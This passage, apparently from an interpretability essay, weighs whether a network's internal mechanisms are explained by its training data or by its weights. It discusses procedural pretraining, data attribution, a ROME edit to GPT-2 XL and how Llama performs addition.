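Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that researchers need to understand both the data and the network, because patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside the network. Some experiments support this. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of data generated by simple algorithms improve particular reasoning skills, and locates the useful structures inside the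 models. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) finds that training on such data first also helps models learn from ordinary text, code and mathematics. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) connects data and network more directly by tracing parts of a network to the training data that formed them and then changing the data to check the link.

However, the training data don't determine which mechanism a network learns, so the mechanism can't be identified from the data alone. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress that networks can reach the same loss with different internal algorithms, which may behave differently on new inputs. They also describe transformers that first approached a general solution to a regression task and later settled on a memorized one, the reverse of what happened in modular addition.

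The opposing argument is that a trained network's output depends only on its weights and input, so identical copies behave the same whatever their training histories. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gives Paris as the Space Needle's location. It did not learn this from any training document, and one can explain the new answer from the edited matrix. Feucht and colleagues likewise traced no training text when they explained how Llama adds.

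I find this convincing as an account of how a network returns an answer. For addition, that account may be enough, since the rules of arithmetic determine whether the answer is right. For a birthday, the weights can explain why the network gives a certain date, but not why that date is correct. That explanation has to come from the training documents, or from whoever edited the weights.
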